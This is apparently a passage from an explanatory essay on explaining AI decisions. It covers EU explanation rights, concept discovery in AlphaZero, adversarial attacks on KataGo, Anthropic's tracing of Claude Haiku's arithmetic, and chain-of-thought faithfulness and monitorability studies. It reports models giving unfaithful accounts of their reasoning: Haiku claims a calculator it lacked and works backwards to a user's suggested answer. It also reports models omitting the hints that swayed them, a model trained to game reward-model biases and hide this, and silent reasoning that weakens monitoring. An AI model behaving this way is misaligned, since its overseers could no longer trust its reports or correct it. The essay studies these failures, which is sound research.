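The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company cannot excuse itself by saying that its system is too complicated. If it claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to the authority or court handling the case, which decides how much the customer may see.

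The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a customer how much different data about her would have changed the result. Suppose a company requires 50 points and a customer has 45. It could tell her that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for another year. The company can find this out by rerunning its program with the extra year, even if nobody there understands what the program has learned.

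Such a statement can be true but omit something important. If the customer would also have passed if she were a man, a company that mentions only her address has hidden the more troubling fact. The Court requires that she be able to understand which of her data the company used. This gives her some protection, because she can at least ask what difference her sex made.

The ruling mainly requires companies to explain why a system gave a particular output. The words "actually applied" imply that the explanation must be faithful, so a plausible story that fits the result is not enough. To describe the principles, a company may have to reveal some of what its system has learned, but it does not have to explain the learning rule that produced the system or prove that the output is correct. The customer can check the data about her under a separate part of the GDPR, and can use the explanation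 to argue that the decision was wrong.

An explanation of this kind could have exposed the fault in the pneumonia network. A hospital that sent an asthmatic patient home would have had to tell him, "Without your asthma, we would have admitted you." Any doctor who heard this would have been alarmed. But the patient would have received the explanation only after the decision, and perhaps too late. These rules might also have given him no right to it if a doctor had treated the score as one consideration among several.

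### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends the right to some decisions in which people also play a part. It covers decisions based on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 86 of the Act, an affected person can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

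Article 86 also concerns why a particular decision was made, but it may require less understanding of the machine than the GDPR does. A bank might explain that its program gave an applicant 430 points, that the bank refuses anyone with fewer than 500, and that an employee found no reason to make an exception. This describes the program's role and the main elements of the decision, even if neither the bank nor the applicant knows why the program gave her 430 points. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. A court that agreed would probably find the bank's answer inadequate. Article 86 does not require anyone to explain the learning rule or everything the system has learned, or to show that the output was correct.

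It is unclear when people can begin to use this right. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its original starting date as 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then postponed the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, but not Article 86. Read literally, the article has therefore applied since August 2026. But the postponed rules include the provision that defines which systems are high-risk, so the right may not apply to any system yet.

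Another part of the 2026 regulation supports the later date. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the postponed rules begin, the Act will generally apply to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that. Every credit-scoring program now in use falls into this group. Someone turned down by such a program today would do better to rely on the GDPR, and may have to even after December 2027 if the bank keeps its old program.

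## AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and what people learned from them

Patients and bank customers want explanations mainly to protect themselves from bad decisions, while board game players want them because they might learn something from a program that beats everyone.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top professional players of the board game Go, four games to one. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGo first learned from thousands of games between human experts and then improved by playing against versions of itself. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned Go and chess entirely from games against itself.

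### How the programs choose a move

Both programs combine neural networks with a search. AlphaZero's network takes in a position and gives a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. AlphaGo used separate networks for the two jobs. The search then works like this:

1. It follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position it has not examined.
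2. The network estimates the result from there.
3. The search adds this estimate to the running average for each move on the line.
4. After many such trials, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

At each step, the search follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*).

*Q* is the move's average estimate so far, and *P* is the probability the network gave it before any search. *N* is the total number of trials from this position, and *n* is the number of trials of this move. The constant *c* sets how readily the search explores moves it has seldom tried.

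Suppose there are only two moves, *c* is 2, and an untried move has a *Q* of 0. The network gives a familiar move a probability of 99% and an odd one 1%. The familiar move leads to positions the network rates at 0.1, and the odd one to positions it would rate at 0.3.

| Trials of familiar move | Trials of odd move | Value for familiar move | Value for odd move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.296 | 0.200 |
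| 163 | 0 | 0.254 | 0.255 |
| 163 | 1 | 0.255 | 0.428 |

After 163 trials, the search tries the odd move, gets a better estimate and starts to favour it. If the network had given that move one chance in 10,000, the search would have needed about 270,000 trials before trying it.

AlphaZero's makers started with random weights and had the program play itself. They repeatedly adjusted the weights to bring the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual results of the games. Samuel's checkers program had also used lookahead to correct its initial evaluations of positions.

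The makers could explain all of this and print how often the search had tried each move, but they could not explain why the network rated one position above another. Samuel had named the 16 features his program used to score positions, whereas nobody has named the 16,384 numbers that a single layer of AlphaZero's network can produce from a position.

In a documentary about the match, a DeepMind engineer called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program", and Dean (2026) basically agrees in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*. Yet Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* quotes one of the program's creators as saying "we have no idea what moves it will come up with". Both remarks can be true because the first is about the method and the second is about what the program learned with it.

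### Move 37

On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's on the fourth. Players had learned that such a move usually gives the opponent too much territory along the edge. According to Dean, the commentators almost unanimously said that no human would play it. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and went on to lose the game. He had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but after seeing the move he said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

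When the engineers looked into the program, they found that it had put the chance of a human playing move 37 at one in 10,000. Google Arts & Culture quotes Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October, as saying that the move went against "all conventional teaching". He called it a moment of inspiration.

The figure of one in 10,000 estimates how likely a human is to play the move, not how good the move is. Most moves that unlikely are blunders. Taken literally, the figure also means that one of every 10,000 professionals would probably play it, so the commentators exaggerated a little. AlphaGo chose the move because its search produced favourable estimates for the positions that followed, and nobody could turn those estimates into a reason that a Go teacher would recognise.

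*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) still treats move 37 as a leading example of knowledge that only a machine had. But a strong program's unusual moves are not always right. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* finds mistakes in the earlier games against Fan Hui, as well as cautious moves that modern programs rate as inefficient. Anyone who wants to learn from a program has to tell its discoveries from its errors, and may need a stronger program to do so.

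### Looking for familiar ideas in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so it might have had nothing in common with human players except the rules. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tested this in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* by searching its network for ideas that chess players already use.

They used probes. A probe is a weighted sum, like the small junk mail filter, but its features are the numbers inside one layer of the network. The researchers took up to 100,000 positions from human games and trained each probe to predict one fact about a position, such as whether a player threatens checkmate. If the probe also succeeds on new positions, that layer contains the information in a form that is easy to read. They repeated this for many concepts, at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's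 training. Some concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess program with human chess knowledge written into its code, and the researchers coded another 116 themselves.

Many of the probes worked well on AlphaZero but poorly on the raw board and on an untrained network, so training had made the information easier to read. For many concepts, the improvement began about 32,000 steps into a million-step training run. The researchers also measured how much each piece contributed to AlphaZero's estimates, and after 128,000 steps these contributions were close to the piece values that beginners learn from books.

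A probe can find information that the network does not use. Probes could read Stockfish's measure of "imbalance" from AlphaZero's early layers, but the measure had almost no influence on AlphaZero's estimates. The match with human ideas was also incomplete. As AlphaZero grew stronger, Stockfish's measure of threats at first matched its internal numbers more closely, then less closely. McGrath and colleagues also broke the network's activity into patterns without naming any concepts in advance, and they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

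AlphaZero's opening moves also developed differently from those of human players. In the earliest recorded human games, White nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares. First moves grew more varied over the centuries, and by the end of the twentieth century they were about as varied as an even choice among four moves. AlphaZero began with an even choice among all twenty possible first moves and narrowed it to the equivalent of about seven. McGrath and colleagues do not know why the two histories differ, but they point out that the human records come mostly from experts, whereas AlphaZero's include its games as a beginner.

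In one well-known opening, Black has two replies that experts consider equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two of the resulting networks gave one reply a probability of around 90%, while the other two strongly favored the alternative. A student who found out why one network favored its reply might therefore learn a lot about that network's training history but very little about chess.

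### Teaching new ideas to grandmasters

A probe can find only concepts that researchers already know to look for. Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts that people did not yet have, so they based their search on AlphaZero's own choices. They first collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, chose different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected.

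They assumed that AlphaZero represents a concept as a direction in the space of its internal numbers, meaning a set of weights, most of them zero. The weighted sum should be at least as high at every step of the preferred line as at the same step of a rejected one:

*v* · *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup>.

Here *v* is the set of weights, and *z*<sup>+</sup> and *z*<sup>−</sup> are the network's internal numbers at step *t* of the preferred and rejected lines. Suppose a layer had only three numbers. The preferred line gives (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 6, 1), while the rejected line gives (2, 3, 4) and then (3, 2, 2). The weights (0, 1, 0) satisfy the condition, since 5 is more than 3 and 6 is more than 2. The second number may then stand for something AlphaZero was trying to increase. If the plan was to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

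This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and some that fitted only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice:

- **Teachability.** They found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on others. To pass, a concept had to help the student more than practice on random positions did. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
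- **Novelty.** They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and as many from human games. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

About seventeen of every thousand candidates remained. The novelty test shows only that an idea fits AlphaZero's games better than the sample of human games, not that no human had ever had it.

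*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names the four grandmasters who took part: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. They tried the first set unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried a new set. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

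| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the natural move is to put a bishop directly on a good square. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, which tempts Black to attack it with a pawn, and then brings it back to the good square. The pawn's advance weakens the black king's position, so in one continuation White can give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for pieces worth six. The grandmaster who saw this puzzle at first solved none of the four puzzles for that concept, and afterwards solved two of four new ones.

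Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, because four people are too few for firm conclusions. They also admit that the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and that the training may just have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. A control group could have tested the second possibility by studying one concept and then solving puzzles for another. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If eight concepts improved and two got worse, the standard error across all thirteen must be at least 0.3. The gain is still probably not pure luck, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published figure suggests.

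If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned them without definitions. Schut and colleagues describe one concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that any such label oversimplifies. Teaching the grandmasters this way comes close to meeting Michie's demand that a learning program improve human performance, but without the explicit rules he wanted. Chess coaches also teach through examples, and a pupil who can find the right move in a new position has understood something even if she can't say what it is.

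### Go players after 2016

Go professionals had no such course, but they could study AlphaGo's games and, from 2017, practise with other superhuman programs. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo, a strong open-source program, to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. A move's quality is 100 minus the percentage points of winning chance it gives up compared with KataGo's choice. If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the player's 52%, the player's move scores 97.

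The quality of human players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory. To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the move at which each game first differed from every earlier game in the database. This move should come later as the database grows, but after 2016 it began to come earlier.

The new moves also became better. Before 2016, the move that took a game off the known path scored on average 0.61 points below other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by about 0.60 points and the new ones by about 1.11, which reduced the gap to 0.09. A gain of 0.6 points is small for a single move, but each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, which the study covers in each game.

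The players had probably learned something general from the programs, because memorising moves can't explain all of their improvement. When Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves had still improved. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, when nearly every game has reached a position nobody has seen before, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations.

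But the study compares periods, so it cannot prove that the programs caused the change. It also rates moves with KataGo, a program of the same kind as those the players trained with. If the players picked up a bias that such programs share, KataGo would rate the resulting moves as better whether or not they helped the players win.

A match in July 2026, ten years after move 37, gives some idea of how much players still had to learn. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, faced KataGo with two extra stones at the start. He trains with AI for more than ten hours a day, and 37.5% of his moves match its suggestions, against an average of 28.5%, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. He lost the first game and said that KataGo's third move had ruined all his preparation. He then won the next two games and the series, as 권 (2026) reports in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*.

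### A gap that amateurs could exploit

The programs could also learn from people. In the fourth game of the 2016 match, Lee played an unexpected move, the 78th, and won after AlphaGo responded with a string of elementary errors. These may not have been only the fault of an early program.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported a much larger fault in KataGo. They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, using KataGo's own network to predict its replies. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although amateurs could beat it. It got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then captured the ring because KataGo did not detect the threat in time. The method also worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts who learned it could beat the programs without computer help.

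KataGo still lost most games even when it searched ten million positions per move. If its network evaluates the ring wrongly in nearly every position the search reaches, a longer search mostly adds more wrong estimates.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs: adding positions of this kind to KataGo's training, which its developer had already done; training a version through nine rounds of attack and defence; and building a program on a different type of network. The first two worked well against the attacks used in training, but newly trained opponents beat all three programs, mostly with variants of the same trick. People see little difference between the variants, and a novice can quickly learn to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of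 itself may never have to learn how to handle a ring of stones.

Before this, anyone watching KataGo would have assumed that it could judge whether a group of stones was safe, because no human could play so well without that skill. That assumption was wrong. McGrath and colleagues' method might have exposed the weakness, but only if someone had thought to probe for rings. The search for an opponent that could beat KataGo revealed it without anyone having to suspect it first, and the winning strategy was simple enough for people to use.

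The gap is a good reason not to rely on a program merely because it usually wins, but it doesn't justify calling KataGo unintelligent. Human players dismissed moves like AlphaGo's move 37 for centuries, and nobody concludes from this that they weren't really thinking about Go.

### What may not be teachable

Some of what AlphaZero had learned was opaque only because nobody had yet found a way to teach it to people. The grandmasters' training may have changed what people understood, but it did not make the program more intelligent.

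How much of the rest people could learn is unknown. Schut and colleagues looked only for concepts that a simple set of weights could capture, and kept only those that another network could learn. Many of the 97.6% that failed this first filter were probably familiar ideas or not useful elsewhere, so the figure doesn't measure how much is beyond people. People and networks may also differ in what they can learn. One grandmaster solved a puzzle before the training but missed AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle for the same concept, which involved giving up material for space.

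The queen sacrifice suggests a possible limit to teaching. It works if Black's pawn has advanced one square, but loses if the pawn is still on its starting square. A grandmaster can learn to look for such sacrifices, but has to calculate each time whether the sacrifice works. Schut and colleagues think the players might have learned more with unlimited time to study. The players would still have had to choose their moves without searching through thousands of positions.

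## How a language model adds two numbers, and what it says it did

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model (a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text) will answer in fluent English when asked why it did something. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared one such answer with what had happened inside the model.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens to make 9. Schools teach this method, but the model had apparently used another one.

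### Two partial answers

The model works on the size of the answer and its last digit at the same time. It does this with features, which are roughly patterns of activity that stand for something.

1. To estimate the size, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate features for a sum of about 92.
2. To find the last digit, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 together activate a feature for adding 6 and 9. This one activates features for a sum ending in 5.
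3. Both results raise the scores of the answers they fit, and 95 fits both.

With invented scores, the last step might look like this:

| Possible answer | Points for size | Points for last digit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 92 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 95 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 105 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The estimate of 92 is 3 too low, but the answer is still correct because 95 is the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would work. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the same sum in more detail and reports a third path, of medium precision. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last layers of the network.

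The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. For example, it is active when the model has to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and its last digit comes from adding 9 and 6. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. So the model had learned something about addition that it could also use in a citation, rather than just memorising that 36 + 59 is 95.

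### Why the model's account is not faithful

An explanation is faithful if it describes the process that produced the output. The model's reply is a good argument that the answer is 95, and anyone can use it to check the sum, but it is only partly faithful. The model does seem to have memorised which digit 6 + 9 ends in, as schoolchildren do. In the school method, though, you add the ones before the tens, in case there is something to carry. The model estimated the size of the answer without first working out the last digit.

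Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training texts, most of which presumably describe carrying. Its ability to add came from training that adjusted its weights until it predicted totals correctly. Because the model learned these skills in different ways, its explanation need not describe how it actually adds.

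People also give false accounts of their own reasoning. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when asked. If a false account of one's own reasoning shows a lack of intelligence, then it does so for these shoppers too.

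Newell and Simon tested theories of thinking against what people said aloud as they worked. The addition case is more of a problem for this method, because testing a theory of Haiku's arithmetic against Haiku's own description would have confirmed the wrong theory.

### How the researchers looked inside

The basic units of a language model are hard to read because one unit may respond to many unrelated things. Researchers suspect that a model represents more concepts than it has units, so that it has to spread each concept over several of them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the units of the first. Its own units are the features. Training reduced the total of

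Σ (*ŷ* − *y*)<sup>2</sup> + *λ* × (penalty for active features).

Here *y* is the output of a layer of the original units and *ŷ* is the second network's imitation of it. The penalty pushes the second network to use few features at a time, and *λ* sets how strongly. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on average for each word or piece of a word. Because each feature is active so rarely, a person can often guess what it represents by reading the passages that activate it most. To study arithmetic, the researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature.

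They then put the features in place of the original units. For a single prompt, they also added whatever corrections were necessary to make this replacement model give exactly the same output as the original. From it they drew an attribution graph, a diagram with arrows between features. The strength of each arrow is

*A* = *a* × *w*,

where *a* is how active the first feature is and *w* is the weight of its connection to the second. A feature becomes active if the arrows into it add up to more than its threshold. Suppose "ends in 6" contributes 3, "ends in 9" contributes 2, and the feature for adding 6 and 9 has a threshold of 4. Neither is enough alone, but together they activate it.

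This arithmetic also explains why the model needs features for particular pairs of digits. Suppose a single feature detected a sum of 5 directly, so that both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 activated it. Each number contributes a fixed amount, and the pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so their combined total equals that of the first two pairs. If both of the first two pairs are above the threshold, at least one of the others must be too, although neither adds up to 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step to recognise a sum.

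Even for a short prompt, the complete graph may have millions of arrows. A program removes the least important parts, which reduces the number of features tenfold but loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, and the researchers group them by hand. The three steps above are a summary made this way.

### Testing the diagram

The diagram describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues changed features inside Haiku itself. When they reversed the activity of the features for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98, as if it were adding 9 and 9. When they reversed "ends in 9", it answered 91, although adding 6 and 6 would give a number ending in 2. They warn readers not to make too much of these particular numbers.

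The answer 98 does not rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1, so the school method would give 98 too. The effects inside the network are better evidence against carrying. Suppressing the features for the last digit left the estimate of size mostly intact, and suppressing the features for size did not change the last digit. A sharper test would replace "6 + 9" with a pair that carries nothing, such as "1 + 2". A model that carried should then answer 83, while one that combined an estimate near 92 with a last digit of 3 should answer 93.

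Ameisen and colleagues cite two other studies that reached similar conclusions by different methods. Nikankin and colleagues described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics". Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models represent a number by its size and by its remainders after division by numbers such as 2, 5 and 10. These findings make it less likely that the two paths are an artefact of one laboratory's tools.

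### What the method leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They write that even in these cases their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that the cases they chose to publish are a biased sample. The sum is one of the successes, and it is also one of the simplest things the model can do.

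The method has several known gaps. The largest replacement model built to imitate Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, and the corrections that make up for it have no interpretation. The method also treats attention, the part of the network that moves information from one word to another, as fixed, so a graph can show what information arrived but not why attention moved it there. The further a change travels through the layers, the more the replacement model's response to it differs from the original's.

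Ameisen and colleagues also ran a replacement model without correcting it for the particular prompt. The original was a smaller research model with 18 layers, and they tested the replacement on words that the original predicted correctly but without great confidence. The best replacement chose the same next word as the original in half the cases, which is impressive for an imitation made of labelled parts but not accurate enough to rely on when mistakes matter.

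A more basic worry is that the imitation may produce the right output in the wrong way. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests the method on a toy network whose workings are known. Suppose the network computes B from A and then C from B. The imitation can show a direct arrow from A to C, and the penalty for active features favors this shortcut because it saves a step. The post offers only preliminary evidence that something similar happens in real language models. Ameisen and colleagues had also noticed a possible case. With a simpler kind of imitation, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other through several layers, but the version they preferred did not show this.

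So researchers' explanations can be unfaithful too. But researchers are better protected against this than the model is, because they can change the original network and see whether their explanation predicts the result.

Researchers can also test reasoning that takes more than one step. To finish a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento. The original model therefore did use an intermediate step, even though the diagram of its computation was incomplete. It also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so this reasoning ran alongside a shortcut that skipped Texas.

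People without access to Anthropic's models can now try the method. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe versions that several groups have built for open models, including small ones from Google, Meta and Alibaba. These versions do not confirm the findings about Haiku, but people can use them to look for the same faults.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Haiku explained its sum after it had answered. Many models now write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. The model can use these steps to produce its answer, so they are more likely to be part of the process than an explanation written afterwards.

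The steps a model writes down sometimes match the computation it performed. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that required the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that it really worked from the square root of 64, and it kept getting the right answer even when the user suggested a wrong one. A second problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku cannot calculate without a tool. In one attempt it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph suggests that it guessed, but the researchers concede that they might have missed a calculation.

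In another attempt, the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. (The true cosine, in radians, is about 0.755.) Its written steps presented 0.8 as the result of calculating the cosine, then multiplied it by 5 to reach 4. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to match.

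The researchers had a clear idea of what they would find when they chose these problems, which they describe as somewhat artificial. But changing the user's suggestion requires no access to a model's internals, so anyone can run that part of the test on any model and on thousands of questions.

### Testing with hints

In the usual version of the test, a researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question and notes its answer. She then asks again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, she checks whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

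Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In their test, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Training the models to reach correct answers raised these rates modestly, then stopped helping. When training instead taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

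Young repeated the test on twelve models whose weights are public. Each answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 answers. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, about 29% of those given with a hint. The models mentioned the hint at rates ranging from 39.7% for one from ByteDance to 89.9% for one from DeepSeek. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did, so low rates are not an unavoidable result of building larger networks.

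The exact percentages are uncertain. When Young applied three methods of judging to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and on hints that appealed to another person's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more than they would by chance. Some switches may also have been unrelated to the hint, because a model wavering between two options can land on the suggested one by chance. In those cases, the hint had no influence for the model to report.

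*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a deeper objection, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A student who hears that her professor favours option B may look for an argument for B, find a good one and write down only that. Every step she wrote may have helped convince her. Her account is incomplete but not false, and any account of a large network's workings must leave out nearly everything.

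This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats each omission as a lie, but the omissions still do harm. The test selects cases in which the answer changed when the hint appeared, so a reader who wants to know whether the model would have answered differently without the hint is missing the most important fact. The student is like the company that tells a rejected customer about her address but not that it would have accepted a man.

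A finding by Cornish and Rogers, which Young also reports, partly fits the objection. On logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If a hint points to the right answer, the model can reach that answer by ordinary reasoning and may not need to discuss the hint. A misleading hint conflicts with that reasoning and gives the model something to write about.

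Many models produce long reasoning that the user may never see, followed by a short answer. In Young's study, keywords connected with the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but in only about 28.6% of the answers, so someone who reads only the answer will see signs of the hint about a third as often. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same gap. A simpler possibility is that answers are short and leave out most things.

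### Working that never reaches the page

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, looked at a different threat to written reasoning. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), report that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

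One of these is a model's need to write anything down. AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* by the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 (2026). The best earlier model had managed only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Both figures estimate the problems' difficulty, not how long the models took.

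Haiku could add two-digit numbers silently, and its account of how it did so was wrong. GPT-6 Astra can do far more silently, so its written account could contain more errors or omissions, though the test does not show that it does. A model that can reason silently may still follow its written steps, just as a person who can multiply in her head may still do her tax return on paper. But when a model could not have solved a problem without writing, it must have used at least some of its written steps. This reason for believing them disappears as silent reasoning improves.

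The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models reason better without written steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes to the network's design have the same effect. Developers aim for better prediction at that stage, so they would have to give up some of it to prevent the trend.

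A model's written reasoning is still useful. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call it an imperfect and possibly fragile opportunity, and recommend using it alongside other safety methods. Reading the reasoning is a reasonable way to discover problems, but it can't reliably rule them out, because the model may leave things out.

### How much can anyone hope to understand?

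Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for looking inside the models instead. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that it was "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be ignorant of how such powerful systems work. He hoped for something like a medical scan that would reveal a model's tendency to deceive, weaknesses and other faults, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027. He also feared that very powerful AI would arrive before the scan was ready.

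An experiment described by Lindsey and colleagues shows what he had in mind. Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained a model to exploit the known biases of the program that scored its answers, and to conceal this. For example, the program gave higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represented these biases. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same texts without the conversation format. In one example, suppressing such features cut the chance that the model would add a verse about the poem from about 48% to 12%.

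Here the scan found a motive that the model had learned to conceal, but the researchers knew it was there. They write that their method would quite likely miss a dangerous computation in a model, and that finding nothing should reassure people very little.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability has the wrong goal. They say complex systems are hard to reduce to simple mechanisms. Meteorologists forecast storms without tracking individual molecules, and a model with hundreds of billions of weights is unlikely to reduce to a description that a person can hold in mind. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather work from the top down, by finding large patterns of activity in a network that accompany behaviour such as lying, and then learning to control those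 patterns.

The numbers give them some support. Haiku's 30 million features are too many for a person to study one by one, even without the connections between them. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained researcher usually needs an hour or two to make sense of one graph, which covers one word of one reply. They name complexity as their most consistent finding.

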